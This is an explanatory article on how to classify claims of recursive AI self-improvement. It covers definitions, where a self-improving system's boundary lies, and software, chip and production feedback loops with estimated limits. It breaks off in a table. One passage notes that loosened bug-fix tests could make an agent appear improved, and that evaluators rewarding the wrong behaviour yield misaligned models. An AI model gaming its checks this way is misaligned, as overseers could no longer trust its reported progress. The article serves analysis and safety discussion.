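# Classifying the channels of recursive AI self-improvement

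## What is being classified, and the parts of an AI system

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, and the improved AI is then better at making the next improvement. AI systems now write code for the companies that develop them, produce training material for other models and run experiments, so the claim that "AI has improved AI" has become common. It can refer to very different events. A chatbot may correct its own draft, an agent may rewrite part of the software it runs on, or a model may help engineers train its replacement. The corrected draft is gone when the user closes the window, while the replacement model may stay in service for months and help build the next one. Classifying such a claim means identifying which kind of improvement it describes.

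The idea of recursive self-improvement predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, expected that "ultraintelligent" machines would one day design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations stop there, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes the condition that follows, which is that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

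Good argued that a machine could design a better one, but this does not show that the improvements would stay large enough, or come quickly enough, to make an explosion. It would help if more intelligence always brought a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010 (collected in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good also had no view on how the later machines would work, writing, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

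Later writers filled that gap in different ways but used the same phrase for all of them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI" in 2001 and 2007, where it meant an AI expanding its own capacity to improve, as well as getting better at its tasks. According to Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky had in mind a program rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Today's AI fits that description badly because its abilities are stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and that come out of a long industrial process. A model that helps with this process usually changes a later model, not itself. People kept saying "self-improvement" anyway, and economists adopted the phrase for what such feedback might do to growth.

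The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) already had several meanings by June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that this publication set off a burst of discussion of RSI on social media. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some people used "RSI" for any feedback from AI to AI development. Others used it only for feedback that makes growth itself speed up, and others, including Anthropic, only for AI development that needs no people. The two researchers stopped using "RSI" as a technical term.

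### How a current AI system is made and run

Most leading AI systems are built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages by which developers turn such a network into a product. They start with training data, a very large collection of text, code, images and other material from across the internet, which staff clean, filter and deduplicate. They also need an architecture, which specifies the network's layers and how information passes between them. Most choose the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the most relevant parts of an input. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts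 the weights to reduce it.

Pre-training trains a model on billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers make it into one by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits training with automatic checks for many recent gains in coding and mathematics, but cautions that those gains may not carry over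 to work that a program cannot mark.

The evaluator is whatever judges the model's output. It may be a test suite, a person, or a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The evaluator is easy to overlook because customers never see it, but it determines what counts as an improvement. If it rewards the wrong behaviour, training produces a model that is good at that behaviour.

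A language model on its own only turns input into output. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with a scaffold of code, prompts, tools and memory that lets it act over many steps. Many papers use the term "harness" instead. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in *What Improves, Who Drives It* as a foundation model plus a harness, working in an environment of tasks.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, work together. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold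 runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. If the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. Running a model in this way is called inference, which also uses chips in data centres and leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose that a month later the same agent fixes twice as many bugs. Several explanations would look alike to the user. OpenAI may have changed the model's weights through more post-training. An engineer may have rewritten the standing instructions or added a better search tool. The model may be allowed to compute for longer before it answers, perhaps because cheaper chips made that affordable. Or someone may have loosened the tests for whether a bug counts as fixed, in which case nothing has improved.

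### Channels, and what AI already works on

A channel is a route by which AI work makes later AI better. Showing that one exists requires evidence both that AI did the work and that later AI improved because of it. For example, a model that writes practice problems opens a data channel only if a later model improves by training on them. AlphaDev, a system from the AI company DeepMind, found more efficient sorting algorithms, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that real-world code now uses such results. This improvement to software provides a channel of AI improvement only to the extent that later AI benefits from the faster sorting.

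The channels can be divided more or less finely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses three broad kinds: better code and designs, better data, and groups of AI agents that divide the labour between them. The first kind includes both chip designs and network architectures, although an architecture is software and a chip has to be manufactured.

The evidence that AI can do the work is most extensive for code. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Lines of code measure quantity, as Anthropic concedes, and are a poor measure of how much faster research goes. A better measure is a test Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos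 Preview reached about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it cannot be used to predict savings on a real training run, but it is a fair way to compare the models with each other and with a person.

Models also supply data. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned other models on the written-out reasoning of its R1 model. Reinforcement learning also needs environments where models can practise. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how firms build these environments and sell them to AI companies. A firm might, for example, hire a private-equity specialist to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. According to invertedpassion, agents are starting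 to improve every part of this process.

AI systems can also contribute to scaffolds and evaluators. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a coding agent that revised its own orchestration code, the part of a scaffold that directs the steps, and then scored higher on benchmarks. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

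AI is weakest at deciding what to research. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Salvaggio describes an experiment from summer 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at abandoning an approach that had plainly failed. Even so, AI's share of the work is growing quickly. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that by September Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

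### Five decisions

Anyone who wants to classify a claim has five things to settle, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Which system is the one improving?
2. What changed?
3. Is the change recursive?
4. How much did people do?
5. Does the case go beyond ordinary AI-assisted progress?

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to speed up the program that feeds data into training runs. The agent rewrites it, the tests pass, the engineer approves the change, and the company's next model finishes training a week early.

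The system has improved if "the system" means the company's whole development process, but not if it means the agent, whose weights and scaffold are unchanged. The wider meaning is legitimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen through an arrangement of agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, without any AI rewriting itself. But classification has to start with the choice between these meanings, because the other answers depend on it.

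The training code changed, while the architecture, data and chips stayed the same. But the company might spend the spare week on more training, and then the gain would show up in the new model's weights. One analyst might reasonably classify the case under training code, because the AI worked on that, and another under weights, because the benefit appeared there.

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ), where X is the thing being modified, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver (the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes), and k counts the rounds. The change is recursive only if its gains reach I. If X gets better each round while I stays the same, the process is repeated optimisation, and Wen (2026) stresses in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that this does not establish recursive improvement. In the invented case, the gains reach I if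 the new model takes over as the coding agent and, thanks to the extra training, finds better speed-ups than the old one could. The gains do not reach I if the company simply keeps the saving.

The engineer picked the target, the agent wrote the code, a test suite that people had probably written checked it, and the engineer approved the result. A single figure such as "90% automated" would hide this division of work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for specifying both how much humans are involved and where. The location matters because a person who only chooses the target can still determine where the whole effort goes.

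The last decision requires comparing progress with the AI to progress without it. Engineers have long used software to build software, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Fortune that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A week saved on one training run looks like a continuation of that practice. To show that it is something more, someone would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without the AI, and whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

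Most published schemes address only one or two of these decisions. Liu and colleagues sort the earlier surveys into two groups. The first covers technical routes, such as which components a method edits and when. The second covers where repeated optimisation ends and recursion begins, and how far the process runs by itself. The METR researchers ask how strong the feedback is and leave the parts aside.

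So two schemes can label the same case differently and both be right, because one may sort by the part that changed and the other by how far the change reaches. Sorted by part, the coding agent's revision of its own orchestration code is a scaffold improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* sorts by reach and classifies the same revision as lasting modification, reserving "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates.

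The schemes differ more subtly on evaluators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a July survey with the same main title as Wen's, gives judges and reward models their own category among the things that can improve. Liu and colleagues put feedback that evolves with experience on their axis for what drives improvement. A better reward model is therefore a target of improvement in the first scheme and a driver of it in the second.

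*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) comes closest to a full scheme. It describes each method along nine dimensions, including what changes, who or what updates it, how often, based on what feedback, and by what criterion an update is accepted. None of the nine compares the result with ordinary AI-assisted progress.

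## Deciding which system is the one that improves

The coding agent sped up the company's training code, which counts as self-improvement only if the "self" is the whole company. Other writers define the self more narrowly, as a model and the successor it builds, or as a single program that rewrites its own code.

### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's "seed AI" has the narrowest boundary. Its designers would build it to become more intelligent mainly by rewriting itself. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, systems not designed for this, such as neural networks, would have a harder time improving themselves.

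Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to define what would distinguish such a program. He divided the work of solving a problem into five levels. Building a bridge is an object-level task. The engineer draws on knowledge, such as how gravity works, and on metaknowledge, or discoveries about how to make discoveries, such as the scientific method. All of this runs on the cognitive level, the brain's circuitry, which people use constantly but cannot inspect. The metacognitive level is whatever built the cognitive level, meaning natural selection for humans and programmers for an AI. Yudkowsky admitted that the lines between levels are partly arbitrary.

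Most tasks don't change an AI's cognitive level. An AI that writes a chess program uses its cognitive algorithms without changing them. But suppose the programming task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself. The AI has then done work its programmers used to do, and in Yudkowsky's terms the metacognitive level has collapsed into the object level.

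Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year to explain why feedback matters. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, so total returns grow linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with it instead, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and is exponential. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why past trends might not continue once the output feeds back into the process, but he did not think that anyone could forecast a real self-improving AI by solving them.

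Some readers objected that humanity has been improving itself for thousands of years. Yudkowsky answered that farming fed more full-time inventors, but their brains worked as before. He wanted a separate term for changes at the cognitive level so that people could argue about whether the two processes behave alike instead of assuming that they do. That is a good reason to keep a narrow term, but it does not make the narrow case more likely. His condition for full recursive self-improvement was demanding, since an AI would have to do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code.

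Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already specified a program that fits the narrow boundary exactly. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

1. The designers load an initial program, p. One part of p deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs.
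2. They write a set of axioms into p. These describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what computation costs, what earns a reward, what is known about the environment, and p itself.
3. They define utility as the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life: u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]. Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end.
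4. The proof searcher runs small programs that build proofs line by line. They can add only axioms and valid inferences, so no false step gets in. They also propose a piece of code, called switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite.
5. The searcher checks whether a proof has reached the target theorem, which states that running switchprog now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is.
6. If it has, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace everything in p, including the proof searcher.

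If the machine leaves p alone, p will keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its resources and its initial way of searching.

A Gödel machine must ignore every change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine can never adopt some helpful rewrites, however long it searches. Limits on time and memory rule out many more. AI developers adopt changes because they tested well, and nobody can derive from billions of weights a proof that changing some of them will raise future reward. This practice contradicts Schmidhuber, who was not worried about the limitation because he thought that humans could do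 little with an unprovable improvement either. *From AGI to ASI* also points out that the Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself.

### A model that builds its successor

Anthropic treats the system that improves as two models, one of which builds the other. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said in June 2026, "We are not there yet." *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses the term for an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which creates a better one still, and so on.

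Anthropic's and Conitzer's wordings sound alike but could lead to different classifications. Suppose a model builds one successor with no human help, but the successor cannot do the same. This satisfies Anthropic's wording, which requires full autonomy and mentions only one successor, but not Conitzer's, which requires a chain. If instead each model in a long chain designs the next with some help from engineers, the process arguably meets Conitzer's wording but does not meet Anthropic's.

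Neither definition requires a model to edit itself. The older model may write the training code or choose the examples for its successor, but its own weights stay the same. Copying is even further from self-editing, because a thousand copies of a model can do more research than one but all have the same weights and abilities. Retraining a model on new examples comes closer because it changes that model's weights, but the model does not choose which weights to change and need not understand what any of them do.

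*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* labels this difference "easy" and "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI creates a more efficient version of itself with exactly the same memories and goals, by some means other than changing the values of its weights. The essay's example, which its author calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one type of internal layer with another without breaking itself. Keeping the same memories and goals is a test of whether the new version is still the same system, and there is no particular reason to expect a successor that a company trains from scratch to pass it. Many people would also say that a model improves itself when it writes its own practice problems and then trains on them, but this fits neither label, because the model has replaced no researchers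 and only the values of its weights have changed.

Product names make the boundary harder to see. Anthropic writes that future versions of Claude could be "continuously improved by Claude itself". "Claude" names a line of models, so this could be true of the line even if no single model ever altered itself. Adding version numbers to such a sentence usually shows which model did the work and which one was improved.

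### A research system with people in it

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought it was a mistake to look for a self in recursive self-improvement. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argued that AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks leads to "recursive technology improvement", which in turn leads to AI services that can do practically any task, including developing new services. The stock of AI technology improves without any agent having to rewrite itself.

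In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described recursive improvement as a gradual process that was already under way, since developers quickly use each advance in their next round of work. His full report for the Future of Humanity Institute distinguishes how a system is developed from what it does. A translation service could therefore become extremely good without being able to develop AI. His later update, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, states that self-transforming agents "have no natural role in recursive improvement". He still regarded powerful self-modifying agents as a concern, but saw much less reason for anyone to build them.

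Yudkowsky had debated a similar question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a "local" leap, in which one AI pulls far ahead of everything else. He thought Hanson expected many specialised AIs to trade knowledge and skills and improve together as an economy, though none could do so alone, but he warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson. His main objection was that human-like skill in a field such as biology research depends on a whole mind, so an AI with that skill could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with only that one skill to an economy that can manufacture toasters and nothing else. He also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned.

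Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, compared minds to cities. New York is valuable because many details fit together, and nobody understands them well enough to design a vastly better city from one deep theory. He expected minds, like cities, to improve gradually for the same reason.

Each side has turned out partly right. Today's leading models are generalists, which fits the toaster argument, and *From AGI to ASI* notes that the specialists in a group of AI agents are often one general model with different prompts. But improvement still happens inside companies, with staff, data suppliers and data centres, which looks much more like Drexler's picture than a seed AI.

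*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this wide boundary into a mathematical model. The modeled system contains the AI models that do research and everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors, which can include people. A "recursive reproduction number" compares the extra research productivity that an improvement feeds back with how much harder further progress has become. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. Growth does not require full autonomy, because people can remain in the process without lowering the number if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous process can still do badly if its output keeps failing evaluation.

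In this model, whether improvement sustains itself can depend on how many organisations are counted as part of the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other, which learns from published papers and shared software. Each laboratory's gains would fade on their own because 0.7 is below 1, but when the two are counted together, one unit at each becomes 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units at each in the next round, so the gains grow. Burtsev states the general condition with a matrix whose entries are Kᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ/σᵢ, where gᵢⱼ is the gain that passes from organisation j to organisation i, and σᵢ is the rate at which research gets harder for i. The network as a whole amplifies its own gains when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1, which can happen even if every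 organisation is below 1 on its own. Burtsev treats his numerical scenarios as demonstrations of the mechanism, so they do not show whether the AI industry is above that threshold.

With a boundary this wide, almost any technical progress counts as the system improving itself, because universities, chip factories and power stations all contribute to AI research and so fall inside the system. Yudkowsky's complaint about farming applies here. Burtsev avoids the problem by asking how strong the feedback is. Without measuring that, we learn very little from drawing the boundary around the whole economy.

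### Improvement through code, data and cooperation

*From AGI to ASI* focuses instead on how an improvement passes from one round to the next. It matches each of its three kinds of improvement with a counterpart in human evolution.

"Genetic" improvement works through instructions and blueprints. In AI, these are code and descriptions of the hardware, including its manufacturing processes, and they correspond to genes in humans. They determine how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it turns data and computing power into ability.

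"Memetic" improvement corresponds to human culture. It works through anything an AI produces that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool, a simulator, a note in an agent's memory or a written-out chain of reasoning. A later model can train on this material, or an existing model can look it up while working. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in this way, while its design stayed fixed. Its neural network guided a search through possible moves, the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training on the results made the network a better guide for the next search.

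"Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation. A group that divides its work well needs fewer resources for the same result and can use the resources it saves to add members and specialise further. Adding agents alone does not count, because the gain has to come from reinvesting those savings. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes this from culture with the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant physics text to hand.

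The comparison with evolution works best for the difference between genes and culture. Human brains have changed little over the past few thousand years while human abilities have grown enormously, and AlphaZero likewise improved while its design stayed fixed. The comparison fails for how designs change. Yudkowsky observed that natural selection works only through small variations on what already exists, without insight into why they work, whereas programmers and coding agents can quickly make large, deliberate changes. *From AGI to ASI* accepts this difference and suggests that the equivalent of genetic improvement could matter much more for AI than genetic improvement has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

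Weights do not fit the comparison well. They result from applying a design to data, so they are not a blueprint. Yet anyone who has the file can copy them, and the copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas children do not inherit their parents' education.

Code can also be hard to separate from data. If an agent writes a search tool and just uses it for a task, the tool is a cultural product, like a textbook, but if the tool becomes a permanent part of the agent's scaffold, it looks more like a genetic change. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the genetic category for artefacts that refer directly to the design of the AI system. This settles many cases, but classifying the search tool still requires deciding whether the scaffold is part of that system.

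The case for cooperation is weaker. People specialise partly because nobody has time to learn every trade, whereas copies of a general model already share all its skills. The gains that groups of agents make today often come from working in parallel, and *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether specialisation will matter much in future.

None of the three mechanisms determines what counts as the system that improves itself. A useful proof can help the model that wrote it, the next model from the same company, or a competitor's model that finds it on the internet. All three would be memetic improvement, but a model has improved itself only in the first case.

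### One event, several verdicts

The table applies four boundaries to three invented events. It covers only whether the system improved itself, not whether the improvement was recursive.

| Event | One AI system | A line of models | A company | The AI field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model speeds up training code, and its successor gets more training as a result | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent rewrites its own scaffold and keeps the change | Yes for the agent, no for the model inside it | Only if later versions use the new scaffold | Yes, if staff use the agent to develop AI | Yes, if the agent helps to develop AI |
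| A model discovers a training method, its owner publishes it, and only a rival uses it | No | No | No | Yes |

Salvaggio describes a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR described the estimate as substantially uncertain. If it is right, it is strong evidence that Anthropic, as a company, used AI to improve its AI faster, but not that any Claude model changed itself. Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement is also not met while people direct the work.

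Salvaggio thinks it is important to ask what exactly the "self" is, because where people draw a system's boundaries can help them understand what it can do. His answer, from November 2026, builds on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the July survey in which Mingguang Chen and two co-authors write that every improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement. On this view, how well a system improves at a task is limited by the automatic check that has replaced a person on that task. Something has to produce the signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that current models cannot do this equally well at every layer of their own design. He also doubts that many instances of one model bring enough variety to keep a closed loop going, and compares such a loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

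*From AGI to ASI* gives a simpler answer to his question in a footnote, which explains that "self" is purely structural and means only that the improvement process feeds into itself, so "recursive auto-improvement" would do just as well. This answers the objection that no single AI survives from one round to the next, since a process can feed into itself even when every model in it gets replaced. It does not answer Salvaggio's point about the signal. *From AGI to ASI* raises the same concern, listing the difficulty of producing good enough feedback quickly enough among the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

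The structural reading also does not specify how much belongs to the process. Salvaggio's point about signals is a reason to consider who or what judges the results. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Defining the system as the agents alone would exclude the people who decided what counted as success.

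## Separating software from chip technology and chip production

Once we know which system improved, the next question is what changed in it. The broadest answer is an input to AI progress, such as better software, better chips or more chips. Writers on the intelligence explosion listed such inputs well before AI could do useful research.

### Yudkowsky's list and Bostrom's three factors

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment in which an AI uses mental work to get better at mental work, and the important quantity is its return. The AI could rewrite its own code, write a successor or an entirely new AI, build a better chip factory, or earn money to buy more server time. Yudkowsky distrusted narrow definitions, so he also counted anything else that adds problem-solving ability. For example, he rejected a definition that required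 an isolated system to increase its own information content, which a machine could fail to do and still invent powerful technologies.

He ranked these options by how soon they would produce gains. An AI that improves 1.001-fold every hour does far better than one that improves 100-fold in a year, because the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year. So an AI would start with its own code, which it can change at once, and leave chip factories for later. Buying computing time comes in between, and it also makes better algorithms more valuable.

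Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the same number of neutrons had all emerged immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Physicists call neutrons that emerge immediately "prompt", and Yudkowsky borrowed the word for an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for new factories.

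In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three factors: algorithms, content and hardware. Content means software outside the core algorithms, such as stored knowledge and libraries of skills. Bostrom considered how hard each factor would be to improve, which he called its "recalcitrance". Even if better algorithms were very hard to find, an AI of roughly human ability might gain a great deal by reading everything people have written, or by running on more machines. He admitted that algorithms and content are hard to tell apart in many systems. This is especially true of neural networks, whose weights hold both what the model knows and how it works out an answer.

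*Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of this chapter, makes the good objection that an AI able to read at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and that its developers would already have used any cheap hardware that helped. Another participant suggested that AIs might be unable to read at all until some sudden advance, but admitted that the advance would then need explaining. The objection now looks stronger, because developers were training models on text from across the internet long before those models could do research. The content that could still make a difference is mostly new data, including data that AI produces.

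Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued against Bostrom that an AI cannot get far by changing its algorithms alone. He considered an AI that makes predictions by updating prior beliefs on evidence. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior beliefs, because these are by definition whatever it did not learn from evidence. Its remaining option is to collect better data from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings.

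This argument shows that there are ceilings, but not that current systems are near them. AI systems can also sometimes generate their own data. AlphaZero did this by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of its games are completely known. But Benthall was right that data can be as slow to obtain as hardware, for instance when an AI needs the results of a laboratory experiment.

### Three feedback loops

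*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts data as software and splits hardware into chip technology and chip production. In each of the three resulting feedback loops, AI improves one of these areas, which then helps produce better AI.

The software loop covers every improvement that does not come from more computing power, such as better training algorithms, post-training, methods for using extra computation when a model answers, and synthetic data (training examples generated by AI). In the central case, AI takes over all research and engineering at the leading AI companies. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker.

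In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by taking over the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. Better chips allow larger training runs and more simultaneous copies of an AI researcher, some of which can work on the next chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but the design makes little difference until they have produced enough chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing enough new chips to match the number already in existence would take about a year, based on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling roughly every twelve months.

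The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, and they build and run the chip factories, known as fabs. The extra chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs. New fabs take years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. AI companies can observe their own staff at work and collect the data needed to automate them, and software's short cycle gives them a strong reason to start there. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but the tasks are more varied, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing an idea may require a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which is consistent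 with software coming first.

The delays do not always follow this order. In a LessWrong discussion of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter pointed out that improvements to ASML's machines often require new fabs, so they belong with the slow changes even though they count as chip technology. An author agreed. The paper's defence is that the quicker parts of each loop will be automated first, and that the resulting progress will shorten the slower delays.

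The minimum length of the delays also limits how explosive growth can be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later paper from the same publisher, Forethought, calls the time it takes to go around a loop once its "generation time". If every generation takes three months, there are only four a year, so capability cannot shoot towards infinity within that year, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but that would probably end once the generation time could get no shorter.

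### How far each loop could run

Davidson and colleagues compare the loops by effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If new software can train the same model with half the computing power, effective compute doubles, just as it would with twice as many chips. They estimate how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add before it hits physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, explains the calculations.

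The note estimates that software's learning efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the note assumed 10²⁹ for training GPT-6, which did not yet exist. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would have to become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient to match a person. But people spend little of their lives studying, and brains had to satisfy biological constraints, so better learners than humans should be possible. The note adds four to ten orders of magnitude for this, and the midpoint, seven, brings the total to about 12.

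**Chip technology** has room for about 6 orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. Only about two of these orders of magnitude are available within the current way of making chips.

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth. AI chips were using between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

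The software figure is the largest for any loop on Earth and among the least certain. When Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) posted the paper on the EA Forum, a reader called OscarD described the software and chip technology limits as "super speculative", but thought the chip production limit was well grounded because the sun's energy output is known. That is fair for the sun's output, but the chip production limit also relies on a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity, which is a guess.

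On LessWrong, another commenter found the software estimate, then 13 orders of magnitude, implausible. The commenter argued that evolution has had a long time to optimise how small children learn about the world, so better schooling would not reduce the total learning needed by much. An author conceded that 13 "seems like a lot", but replied that rough calculations easily gave more than eight orders of magnitude beyond human efficiency, and that the figure was meant as an ultimate physical limit. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle the question.

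Another problem is that some software gains have no fixed size. Suppose a new algorithm takes n steps to process n items where the old one took n². The new one is 1,000 times faster on 1,000 items and a million times faster on a million items, so its contribution to effective compute depends on which problems people use it for.

The unit for chip technology also misses some advances. Someone who finds a cheaper way to manufacture the same chip has improved chip technology without changing how many operations the chip performs per joule. An author agreed and said they chose the unit to get a clean estimate. The combined limit for chip technology and production should still hold, but it can be hard to assign a particular advance to one or the other.

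### Three intelligence explosions

The loops combine into three types of intelligence explosion, distinguished by which loops progress needs to become very fast. The limits for each type are the sums of the limits for its loops.

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | Who would control it | Countries likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 12 | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States |
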